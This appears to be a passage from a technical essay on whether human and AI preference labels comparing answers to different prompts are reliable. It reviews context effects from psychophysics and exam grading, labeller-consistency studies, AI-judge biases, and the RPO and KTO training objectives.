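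Several findings support this. The shifts occur after people listen to strong tones without judging them, but weak tones have little or no effect. The shifts disappear when the two pitches are so close that they excite the same region of the inner ear. Context affects the apparent lengths of horizontal and vertical lines separately, and different cells in the visual cortex detect the two orientations. It does not separately affect the apparent lengths of lines in two colours. Sugar and vanilla seem alike to people but act on different senses, and context affects them separately.

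Arieh and Marks also tested whether people hear the tones differently or just decide differently. People respond faster to louder sounds, so the study asked them to identify the pitch of each tone as fast as possible. If context only made people readier to give one response, the faster responses should have come with more errors. When the other low tones were quiet, people identified a low tone faster and with fewer errors, so the tone probably sounded louder to them.

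The inner ear and the visual cortex don't separate recipes from medical answers in this way. A second experiment on choices is open to the same doubt. In *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes*, Stewart and Chater had 32 students choose the louder of a tone and a hiss. After a trial that paired a quiet tone with a loud hiss, the students chose the hiss more often from an otherwise evenly matched pair. Each sound seemed closer in loudness to the previous sound of its own kind. But the effect almost vanished when the tone and the hiss swapped ears, which suggests that it arises before the brain combines the signals from the two ears.

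Stewart and Chater's result is also the opposite of Marks's. They found that a loud hiss made the next hiss seem louder, whereas Marks found that a session full of loud tones at one pitch made tones of that pitch seem softer. Even if both effects occurred with texts, a developer could not predict from these experiments which would be stronger in a given session.

The best reason to expect an effect on texts comes from an experiment on pay that Mellers and Birnbaum describe. Mellers gave people the salaries and merit ratings of hypothetical members of a university department and asked how unfair each person's pay was. People considered a salary fair when its position among the salaries matched the person's position among the merit ratings. The distributions of both affected the judgments, as an extension of range-frequency theory predicts. Sensory adaptation cannot explain this, because people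 were comparing figures. Asking whether a recipe serves its prompt as well as a medical answer serves its own has much the same form. But people know that pay within a department is supposed to follow merit, which gives them a reason to match positions, and the instructions for a cross-prompt comparison may not give them one.

### Numbers, awards and dictionaries

Some context effects disappear when people see both items. In 1999, Michael Birnbaum had some people rate how large the number 9 is and others rate the number 221. The average rating was higher for 9, though nobody who saw both numbers would choose 9 as the larger. Presumably people compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with numbers in the hundreds, so 9 seemed larger for its group.

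The result also rules out the remedy of having each person rate only one item so that no earlier item can influence the rating. E. C. Poulton had recommended this, but Mellers and Birnbaum objected that it only makes the context different for every item. They had found a similar reversal. Under some instructions, students with the light set gave a pattern of 27 dots a higher number than students with the dark set gave a pattern of 40 dots, although every group rated 40 dots higher than 27 dots.

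Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986) offers the explanation that an item evokes its own standard of comparison, drawn mainly from things of the same kind. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) applies this to punitive damages, the sums that juries award to punish a defendant. People who judge a case of business fraud on its own compare it with other frauds, so one that is very bad for a fraud outrages them, even if they think physical injuries are much more serious in general. When they compare it directly with a case of another kind, their judgments can shift greatly or reverse. The same happens when people say how much they would pay to protect different kinds of public goods.

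Sunstein and colleagues distinguish this from what they call the translation problem. In an earlier study, they had people in Texas judge 28 cases of injury from faulty products, and found that the resulting awards fitted a simple formula:

$$\text{award in dollars} = \text{outrageousness} \times \text{severity of harm} \times \text{translation factor}$$

Social groups agreed closely on how to rank the cases, but people had no shared sense of how many dollars a given degree of outrage was worth. Differences in how people convert outrage into dollars are purely a scale effect, as the first premise describes, and a direct choice eliminates them. Comparing a case with other frauds, however, changes how outraged people are, so the first premise is false here. A direct choice still helps because the second case becomes part of the context and reminds people that there are worse things than fraud.

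A direct choice might not remove the whole effect. Someone who sees an injury case beside a fraud case may still be influenced by all the other frauds they have in mind. If they change their mind, that doesn't prove the later judgment is right. In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, their reply to critics, Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that Mark Kelman doubts whether coherence across categories matters so much. It matters more for a reward model than it might in court, because the model has to place all answers on one scale.

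According to Sunstein and colleagues, people also agree less on how to rank cases when the cases involve different kinds of harm. They quote the judge Stephen Breyer, who suggested that anyone who doubted this should ask their friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment each deserves, and see whether the lists match.

Lower agreement between labellers would change what a reward model learns even if the labellers favoured neither topic. Suppose that 80% of labellers choose the better of two recipes, but only 65% choose the better answer when a recipe and a medical answer differ in quality by the same amount. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into score differences of 1.39 and 0.62. A developer who trained one model on both kinds of comparison would be training it to score the recipe and the medical answer less than half as far apart as the two recipes.

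Judging items together also helps people use information they could not interpret when judging one item alone. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee used two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one in perfect condition, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

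Joint judgment helped here because both dictionaries had a number of entries. Comparing two answers to the same medical question can help a labeller in the same way. If one warns about a dangerous combination of drugs and the other doesn't, the omission is easy to see. A pancake recipe beside the medical answer gives no hint that a warning is missing. The recipe and the medical answer visibly share only length, layout, tone and polish. A cross-prompt choice may therefore draw attention to the qualities that a developer would least like to reward. It may also exaggerate their importance, since a user normally reads one answer at a time and wouldn't notice that it was less neatly formatted than an answer to somebody else's question.

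### Scripts from easier and harder exam papers

Even if context doesn't distort the choice, a labeller choosing between answers to different prompts may not allow enough for one prompt being harder than the other. Neither premise covers this source of error.

School examiners face this problem every year when they set grade boundaries, partly by reading candidates' scripts, so that a grade means the same on an easy paper as on a hard one. Good and Cresswell (1988), in *Grade awarding judgements in differentiated examinations*, studied examinations with components of different difficulty. *The reliabilities of three potential methods of capturing expert judgement* reports that they repeated the boundary-setting meetings in French, history and physics with parallel groups of judges. The groups' decisions differed only slightly, but a higher proportion of candidates generally reached each grade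 on the easy components than on the hard ones.

Good and Cresswell concluded that comparable standards should be defined using statistics on candidates' results as well as examiners' judgments. British examiners still speak of the "Good and Cresswell effect", which Scharaschkin (2018) defines as a tendency to compensate too little for differences in difficulty between papers. Examiners are more impressed than they should be by a good performance on an easy paper. The close agreement between the groups doesn't show that their judgments were right, because they shared this error.

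The effect is easy to write down. Let $g$ be the merit of an answer after full allowance for the difficulty $d$ of its prompt, so that the performance on the page is $g - d$. If labellers add back only a share $\kappa$ of the difficulty, their impression is

$$(g - d) + \kappa d = g - (1-\kappa)\,d$$

Suppose a recipe has a merit of 6 and a difficulty of 1, and a medical answer has a merit of 7 and a difficulty of 4. If labellers allow for half of the difficulty, their impression is 5.5 for the recipe and 5 for the medical answer, so they choose the recipe. If they allow for three quarters, the impressions are 5.75 and 6, so they choose the medical answer. The error $(1-\kappa)d$, where $\kappa$ is the share of the difficulty $d$ that labellers allow for, is a prompt offset because it is the same for all answers to a prompt. It therefore cancels in same-prompt comparisons, but the reward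 model learns it from cross-prompt comparisons.

This is an error only if, under the guidelines, the best possible answer to a hard question fully serves the user. If such an answer only partly serves the user, labellers don't need to allow for difficulty. If the guidelines leave this open, some labellers will probably allow for difficulty and others won't.

Good and Cresswell's examiners were setting grade boundaries, which is closer to rating than to choosing. Examination boards have since studied comparative judgment, in which examiners look at two scripts and say which is better. There is little reason to expect direct comparison to make it easier to allow for difficulty, because an examiner comparing a script from a hard paper with one from an easy paper still has to work out how well the first candidate would have done on the easier questions.

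Examiners may nevertheless trust such comparisons too much. In *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?*, judges in history and physics were more confident in their relative judgments than in their absolute ones. But when two scripts had similar marks, the relative judgments were well short of 100% accurate. Those judgments could at least be checked against the marks, whereas a labeller who compares a recipe with a medical answer has nothing similar to check against.

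Differences in difficulty matter in practice. *Placing candidates who take differentiated papers on a common grade scale* compares three ways of combining results from easier and harder versions of an examination. Two statistical adjustment methods gave very similar grades, but grading each version separately, without adjustment, gave a substantial proportion of candidates different grades. The paper recommends statistical adjustment. Such adjustment would be harder for language models, because an examination board can estimate the difficulty of each version from many candidates' results, whereas a typical training dataset has only two answers to each prompt.

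### Which pairs of prompts are at risk

The argument for direct choices is strongest when the prompts are of the same kind and similar difficulty, such as requests for pancake and waffle recipes. The same criteria apply to both answers, and labellers probably have the same context set for both, so earlier reading shifts their impressions of each by about the same amount. A direct choice is then better than two ratings from different sessions because it removes differences in how people use the rating scale.

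Choosing directly can also work for very different prompts if the labeller can apply a shared standard without relying on an impression. A correct answer to an arithmetic problem is better than a wrong answer to a geography question, no matter how many good or bad answers the labeller has just read. This resembles the choice between 9 and 221. But if both answers are correct, the labeller can't use correctness to choose between them and has to rely on impressions of clarity or style.

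The second premise is most likely to fail when the prompts share no criteria, as with a request for a poem and a question about tax. A labeller can hardly compare the poem's rhythm with the accuracy of the tax advice, and would naturally ask instead whether the poem is better for a poem than the tax advice is for tax advice. The choice then depends on which poems and which tax advice the labeller remembers. The first premise also fails if reading many excellent poems makes the next one seem worse, rather than just changing the score labellers give it. The experiments on the senses show that such changes of impression occur, but not how large they would be for texts.

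When one prompt is much harder than the other, the choice can be wrong even if both premises are true. This may be the most common problem, because real prompts range from trivial requests to questions that nobody can answer. Comparing the recipe with the medical answer is open to all of these errors, because the two have different context sets, few criteria in common and unequal difficulty.

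## What has been measured in labels of language-model answers

There is less evidence on how people judge language models' answers than on how they judge salaries, tones or exam scripts. Most of it concerns ratings or comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The main exception is a 2024 study in which people chose between answers to different prompts.

### Two thousand human comparisons

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected 2,000 comparisons from people while developing a training method that uses cross-prompt labels. Some prompts asked for a summary of a Reddit post, and others were ordinary requests to a chatbot. Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each comparison. They judged accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and could call the answers equal. The researchers also collected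 about 50,000 labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

Cross-prompt labels can show which of two rejected answers people prefer. In one example, a user asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching, and the model suggested dry skin as the cause and a bath as the remedy. Another user asked for chili recipes, and the model replied that it had no experience in cooking. Each answer had lost to a better answer to its own prompt, so same-prompt labels record both as rejected. When people compared the two, they preferred the answer about the dog because it at least answered the question.

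People agreed with each other less often when the prompts differed:

| Agreement between people | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Chatbot answers | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The study's text gives the cross-prompt average as 68%, but these figures average 65.4%. Only 65.4% is consistent with the study's reported overall average of 67.5%.

If the comparisons were split evenly, each figure is based on about 500 of them. The drop of seven points for summaries is then unlikely to be due to chance, while the drop of 1.3 points for chatbot answers could easily be. If shared criteria were all that mattered, the drop should have been smaller for summaries, because two summaries have more criteria in common than a recipe and a medical answer do. The extra reading may explain the larger drop, since a worker comparing summaries of different posts has to read and remember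 two posts instead of one.

Agreement of 62% may also be only about 8 points above chance. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers counted half a match when only one of the two labels was a tie. If they scored these labels the same way, workers who guessed at random but called a tie 29% of the time would agree about 54% of the time.

When both answers had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, workers chose a winner in 71% of cross-prompt labels and a tie in 29%. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that same-prompt comparisons miss real preferences. It shows that people are willing to choose, but a worker who is torn between two unlike answers can still pick one.

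### Would a perfect judge also reverse the labels?

In the study's pairs where one answer had won its same-prompt comparison and the other had lost, the answer that had lost beat the one that had won 19% of the time, and another 28% of the pairs were ties. Bansal and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. They attribute the finding to both human and AI annotators, so the percentages don't describe people alone.

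Reversals would occur even if context had no effect, because an answer that lost the comparison for its own prompt can still be better than an answer that won for another prompt. In the table at the start, for example, a perfect judge would prefer the worse recipe to the better medical answer.

To see how often this should happen, suppose that the average quality of answers varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and that answers to one prompt vary around their average by the same amount, both following normal distributions. The better of two answers is then $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$ above its prompt's average, on average, and the worse of two is as far below. The gap $G$ between a winner from one prompt and a loser from another has

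$$\text{mean} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13, \qquad \text{variance} = 2 + 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\right) \approx 3.36$$

The loser is the better answer when $G$ is negative. If $G$ is treated as normally distributed, the probability of this is $\Phi(-1.13/1.83)$, or about 27%. In the study, the loser was judged better in 19 of every 72 pairs that were not ties, or 26%.

The close match is partly luck, because the result depends on the assumptions:

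| Assumption | Share of decisive choices won by the loser |
|---|---|
| All prompts have the same average quality, and judges make no errors | 17% |
| Prompts vary as much as answers do, and judges make no errors | 27% |
| The same, but judges call the closest 28% of pairs ties | 20% |
| All prompts have the same average quality, and judges make random errors | 27% |
| Observed | 26% |

The first figure is exactly one sixth, the chance that two given answers out of four are the worst two. The errors in the fourth row are large enough that two people choosing between answers to the same prompt would agree 75% of the time. Errors of that size are plausible for these workers. Real differences between prompts, ordinary mistakes, or both could therefore produce the observed share without any effect of context.

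The context effects that matter most for training would make reversals rarer. If people judged each answer only against other possible answers to its own prompt, a winner from one prompt would look good and a loser from another would look bad, so they would nearly always choose the winner. A high share of reversals therefore suggests, if anything, that labellers take some account of the level of each prompt. The data can't show whether they get that level right. Testing this still requires an experiment that changes the surrounding prompts and checks whether choices between the same answers change.

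### The same person and the same text, but a different rating

If a person rates the same answer twice and gives it different scores, the answer's quality can't be the reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers during their own conversations, on a slider from 1 to 100 that showed no numbers. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

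By this definition, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile, though. The study reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all PRISM pairs. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by more than 58 points on average to produce that figure. But 44 of the inconsistent pairs were exact repeats of the same prompt and answer, and these differed by only 35 points on average.

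One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 repeats as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They distinguish the two mainly by the reply's content, since a greeting offers little to have a preference about, and don't account for what the person had just read. If a rating rose from 50 to 100 after several bad replies, this would be a context effect, but it would look like a non-attitude in their classification.

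PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, the same person's harm ratings for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls 100 and a similar request in more technical language 0. Ratings were more consistent about which of two prompts was more harmful. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, and only 8% of ratings scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

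The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift caused by this filtering, but in the body they are the difference between the two groups. If filtering removed the less consistent half, and both halves had rated equally many prompts, the average would rise by only about 6.6 points.

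The filtered verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a harsh rater may look reliable only because the scale ends there. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it by choosing different kinds of people. The result does show that the verdicts from a fixed harm threshold depend heavily on whose ratings a developer uses, which is a failure of level comparability between raters, whatever its cause.

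The same problem appears in aesthetic judgments. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that individual annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Some gave the lowest or highest score in 10% of their ratings, while others did so in 81%. Rankings based on the annotators' pairwise choices agreed more closely than rankings based on their ratings.

### How many raters it takes, and whether they read or listen

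In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured how much of a rating depends on the answer and how much on the rater. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, with two answers each. They analysed ratings from 94 people, some of whom read the answers while the others heard them in a synthetic voice. Each person rated the answers to about 20 prompts on a slider without numbers.

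Differences between the answers accounted for 24% of the variation in single ratings of written answers, and the rest came from differences between raters and from noise. For spoken answers, the share was 31%. Averaging about nine raters increased the reliability to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio, where 1 is perfect, but most preference datasets have far fewer raters per answer. Because these figures pool all the prompts, they don't show how much of the reliable variation comes from differences in the average rating between prompts and how much from differences between the two answers to the same prompt.

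Ratings did not drift over the session, although people worked faster as they went on. This does not rule out the theories of context, because the prompts came in random order. Some people saw a given answer after good ones and others saw it after bad ones, so contrast could have raised some ratings and lowered others without changing the average. The session was also short, and the quality of the answers did not change as it does when a developer introduces a stronger model. Order had a clear effect within each pair, where the second answer tended to get the higher rating.

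On average, people who listened to the answers rated them about 7 points above the original PRISM ratings, while people who read them came within half a point of the originals. Pooling the two groups' ratings would therefore make spoken answers seem better, even though the words were the same. When readers chose a winner, they had rated the two answers 42 points apart on average, compared with 28 points for listeners. A choice label thus stood for a larger difference for readers than for listeners, which is a problem for difference comparability.

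The text and audio groups picked the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because many pairs were close and agreement was higher among pairs with a clear difference. But a separate analysis found that switching from text to audio shifted preferences in different directions on different prompts. Subtracting a constant from all the audio ratings would correct their average level but would not remove those shifts.

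### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with direct choices on 500 pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt. One group of 13 workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose between the two answers or called them equal. The ratings and choices agreed in only 40.6% of cases. If both measured hidden quality, the answer with the higher rating would also have won the direct comparison.

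Most of the disagreement involved ties. In 45% of cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of cases and the same winner in 27.3%. Agreement was still poor. Counting shared ties, the ratings and choices matched in about 41% of cases. They would have matched in about 33% even if they had been unrelated, as long as each had still given every verdict as often as it did.

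Different people did the rating and the choosing, which may account for some of the disagreement. A further comparison better isolates the effect of context. The researchers also collected ratings of both answers together, on the same scale from 1 to 7. These led to a different verdict from the ratings of single answers in 58% of 500 comparisons. Because the scale was the same, the difference between rating and choosing can't fully explain the disagreement. The researchers suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see both answers, as the buyers of second-hand dictionaries did.

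Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement between ratings and preferences when the same people gave both. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer for helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose the better one and said by how much. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

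This correlation probably overstates how well the methods agree. The annotators had just rated the answers, so they could have made their choices fit the ratings. The researchers also averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pairs with the largest disagreements. Before this processing, agreement between annotators on the preferences was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

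Even so, the choices showed differences that the ratings had missed, with a consistent winner in 45.5% of pairs that had equal helpfulness ratings. A five-point scale has too few steps to separate two good answers, and the annotators had no option to call the answers equal. They chose the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% versus 36.5%), though the second answer may have come from stronger models more often.

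The two studies suggest that ratings and choices agree well when the same person makes both judgments with both answers in view, but poorly when different people make them in different settings. The second situation is more relevant to cross-prompt training, because in an ordinary rating task nobody rates the recipe and the medical answer side by side, and the two ratings often come from different people.

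### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. An AI judge does not get tired, and it can make each judgment without any memory of the last one. But its prompt often contains other material, such as an earlier score or a batch of other answers. Researchers can change that material while keeping everything else the same, so the experiments on AI judges are better controlled than any available on human labellers.

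Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from the range below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition. Ratings fell by 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for two of the Llama models. The share of Claude's ratings that reached the passing score of 4 fell by 22 percentage points.

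This effect differs somewhat from the anchoring found in experiments with people. Where the researchers looked more closely, it mattered little whether the earlier score was very low or only fairly low. The score was always below the passing mark, so a judge could reasonably take it as a report that somebody had found the text inadequate. Asking one of the models to reason step by step, or warning it to ignore the earlier score, did not reduce the effect on its ratings. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that six small models mostly shifted their numerical estimates towards irrelevant numbers, but estimating a quantity is a different task from judging a text.

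Earlier verdicts can also have the opposite effect. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals in 200 different random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Up to about half of this 6.4-point gap could arise because each proposal appears only once per batch, so the
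proposals left after a good one are slightly worse on average. If every proposal always got the same verdict, this would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. But in a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality, all three judges were still more likely to accept a proposal after a rejection. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect reached back as far as three proposals.

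The judges were also stricter in some batches than in others, although every batch contained the same proposals. In the fitted model, this strictness has a standard deviation of about 1.1 for GPT-5.4-mini, on the scale of a Bradley-Terry score. A proposal with a 50% chance of a favorable verdict in an average batch would have a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. Two answers graded in separate batches can therefore get different verdicts even when the judge, the guidelines and the rest of the material are identical.

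Li and Ding show that random order and averaging still identify the best item in a pool, under mild conditions. But these methods can give wrong comparisons between groups, such as recipes and medical answers. Suppose two recipes both have a quality of 2 on the logistic scale, while two medical answers have qualities of 0 and 4, so both groups average 2. The judge would accept 88% of the recipes and 74% of the medical answers, because the acceptance rate levels off at high quality. The recipes would wrongly appear better on average, and more batches would make that conclusion look more certain.

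*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tests the effect of surrounding items most directly, by sorting the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25. Five small open models judged whether comments were harmful and whether students' answers were correct. A new batch changed 11% to 22% of their decisions, whereas trivial changes to the prompt, such as relabelling the items, changed at most about 8%. In four larger models, a new batch changed 6% to 15% of decisions. Only 3% to 4% of judgments about whether a review was positive changed, presumably because few of them were in doubt.

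Small shifts in an impression are enough to change many decisions. If a change of batch leaves a correlation of $\rho$ between an item's old and new scores, and the threshold is at the median, the share of decisions that change is

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

This is 4.5% with a correlation of 0.99 and 14.4% with a correlation of 0.9. Conventional accuracy checks would miss most of the damage. Batched and single judgments differed by at most 0.033 on a standard measure of how well the judgments separate items by their human labels, because the shifts that hurt some items helped others.

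For these models, the order of the other items and the item's own place in the list mattered more than which items shared the batch. This does not look much like range-frequency theory, in which order makes no difference. The choice of items on its own accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation between batches, but it still matters because shuffling a batch can't remove its effect. More than half of the changed decisions remained after a majority vote over nine different orders of each batch.

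Judgments made in batches also don't converge on those a model makes when it sees each item alone. Even the majority judgment across fifteen random batches disagreed with the single judgment on 8% to 18% of items. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them alone, but 31% in batches. A developer who had a model judge recipes one at a time and medical answers in batches could thus create a difference in level between them that was unrelated to quality.

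Asking an AI for choices instead of ratings may not avoid these effects. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of various products. All of the models chose the premium version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat rather than a routine replacement. Similar cues attached to earlier products also shifted choices on a later, neutral question. These results are only indirect evidence about preference labels, because the purpose of a purchase can be a good reason to spend more.

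Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. This removes the influence of neighbouring items, but it does not by itself place the judgments on one scale. An AI judge that sees only a recipe could rate it as good for a recipe, while one that sees only a medical answer could apply a stricter standard. Similarly, people who saw only the number 9 rated it as larger than people who saw only 221 rated that number.

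## Training objectives that compare answers to different prompts

Researchers have trained models on comparisons between answers to different prompts, though people seldom made those comparisons. Four approaches from 2024 differ in the source of the cross-prompt judgment. Relative Preference Optimization treats an answer that beat another answer to its own prompt as also better than the losing answers to other prompts, without anyone comparing them. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization uses labels that mark single answers as good or bad, and compares all the answers with one reference point. In Joint Preference Optimization, a judge reads answers to two different prompts and picks one. Sun, Shen and Ton gave a theoretical argument for collecting such choices and tested it with a simulated judge.

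### Winners against the losers from other prompts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, start from ordinary same-prompt labels. In their example, one user asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and another asks why sunlight matters for plant growth. A bad answer to the sunlight question would probably also be a bad answer about photosynthesis, so they train the model to favour the good photosynthesis answer over both bad answers. For a batch with $M$ winners and $N$ losers, the loss is

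$$L = -\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma(s_{ij}), \qquad s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}\right)$$

The example and the formula don't quite match. The formula scores the losing answer under its own prompt $x_j$, so it doesn't measure whether that answer would suit the photosynthesis question.

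The weight $\omega_{ij}$ depends on how similar the prompts are:

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(-d_{ij'}/\tau)}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two prompts, which is zero if the prompts are identical. The parameter $\tau$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only same-prompt pairs have nonzero weight and the method reduces to DPO.

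DPO's expression for the reward contains the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels when both answers belong to the same prompt. When the prompts differ, the difference $\beta\log Z(x_i) - \beta\log Z(x_j)$ remains, but Yin and colleagues leave it out. Since $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers, $\beta\log Z(x)$ measures how well that model answers the prompt, with extra weight on its best answers. Leaving it out therefore assumes that the reference model answers every prompt equally well. In the pancake example from the first section, the term is about 1.4 when the two answers score 2 and 1, and 6.4 when they score 7 and 6. If medical answers had the lower scores and recipes the higher ones, the omitted difference would be 5, which is five times the gap between the two answers to either prompt.

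Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have similar values of $Z$, and that dissimilar prompts get too little weight for the difference to matter. They list the assumption of a constant $Z$ among the method's limitations. The argument about dissimilar prompts is the weaker of the two, because many small weights can add up to a large one. In the main experiments, each GPU handled eight prompts at a time, with $\tau$ at 0.5. If the other seven prompts are unrelated to a given one, at a distance of 0.9, each gets only 8% of the total weight, but together they get 54%.

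The loss also can't discover that one prompt has better answers than another. Let $o_i$ be the average implicit reward of the two answers to prompt $i$, and $g_i$ the gap between them. If two prompts give each other the same weight $\omega$, their winners and losers produce two cross-prompt terms:

$$s_{ij} = \omega\Big[(o_i - o_j) + \tfrac{g_i+g_j}{2}\Big], \qquad s_{ji} = \omega\Big[(o_j - o_i) + \tfrac{g_i+g_j}{2}\Big]$$

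The sum of the two terms depends only on the gaps within the prompts. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the combined loss for given gaps is lowest when $o_i = o_j$, so training pulls the levels of the two prompts together regardless of how good the answers are. Human context effects can enter only through the same-prompt labels, but the objective presumes that the winner on one prompt is better than the loser on another. This is often false. In the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, the loser won or tied nearly half the time.

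The training results depend heavily on the weights. Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data and used GPT-4 to compare Mistral's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt pairs only | 72.3% |
| All pairs in the batch, equal weights | 68.4% |
| 80% of the weight on same-prompt pairs, the rest spread evenly | 69.9% |
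| Weights by similarity, winners and losers drawn separately | 75.0% |
| Weights by similarity, both answers to each prompt in the batch | 78.5% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that only related prompts make useful pairs. But the reported percentages are consistent with a test on 256 prompts, and with so few, the measured difference between two equally good models has a standard error of up to 4 points. The deficit under equal weights could easily be chance, and even the 6-point gain is uncertain. If similarity weights really leave half of the total weight on unrelated prompts, it is also odd that they did so much better than the 80% scheme. Either the few related pairs in a batch are very valuable or chance contributed to the result.

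On Reddit summaries, the method beat DPO by less than 2 points. The best evidence for it comes from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 varied instructions. There, the version with both answers in the batch won 38.9% of comparisons, compared with 30.8% for DPO and 31.2% for the version that drew winners and losers separately.

### One reference point for good and bad answers

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs no pairs at all. A thumbs up or down on a single answer is enough. The name comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people experience outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the implicit reward, the loss is

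$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1-h)\big], \qquad h = \begin{cases}\sigma(\hat r(x,y) - z_0) & \text{if the label is good}\\ \sigma(z_0 - \hat r(x,y)) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

The weight $w(y)$ is normally 1, but developers can change it when good labels greatly outnumber bad ones. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies the method to image generators, describes $z_0$ as an average over all prompts in the dataset. In practice, developers estimate it from mismatched outputs within a training batch (*SLIME*, 2026). If training raises the probability of a good answer by distorting everything the model writes, $z_0$ rises too and the loss does not fall.

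Nobody compares two prompts here, but a shared $z_0$ still makes an assumption about how people's standards vary between them. Suppose a judge calls an answer good with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - t(x))$, where $t(x)$ is the standard for that prompt. Replacing the reward with DPO's expression for it gives

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x) - t(x)\big)$$

This agrees with KTO's formula only if $t(x) = z_0 + \beta\log Z(x)$ for every prompt, which means the judge must apply a higher standard to prompts that the reference model already answers well.

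A judge who applies one absolute standard would violate that condition, while one who compares recipes with the model's usual recipes, and medical answers with its usual medical answers, would come closer to meeting it. Ratings made this second way don't share a common scale, but they suit KTO better than perfectly consistent ratings would. They fit only roughly, because KTO does not fit the probabilities of the labels and because people also remember answers from elsewhere.

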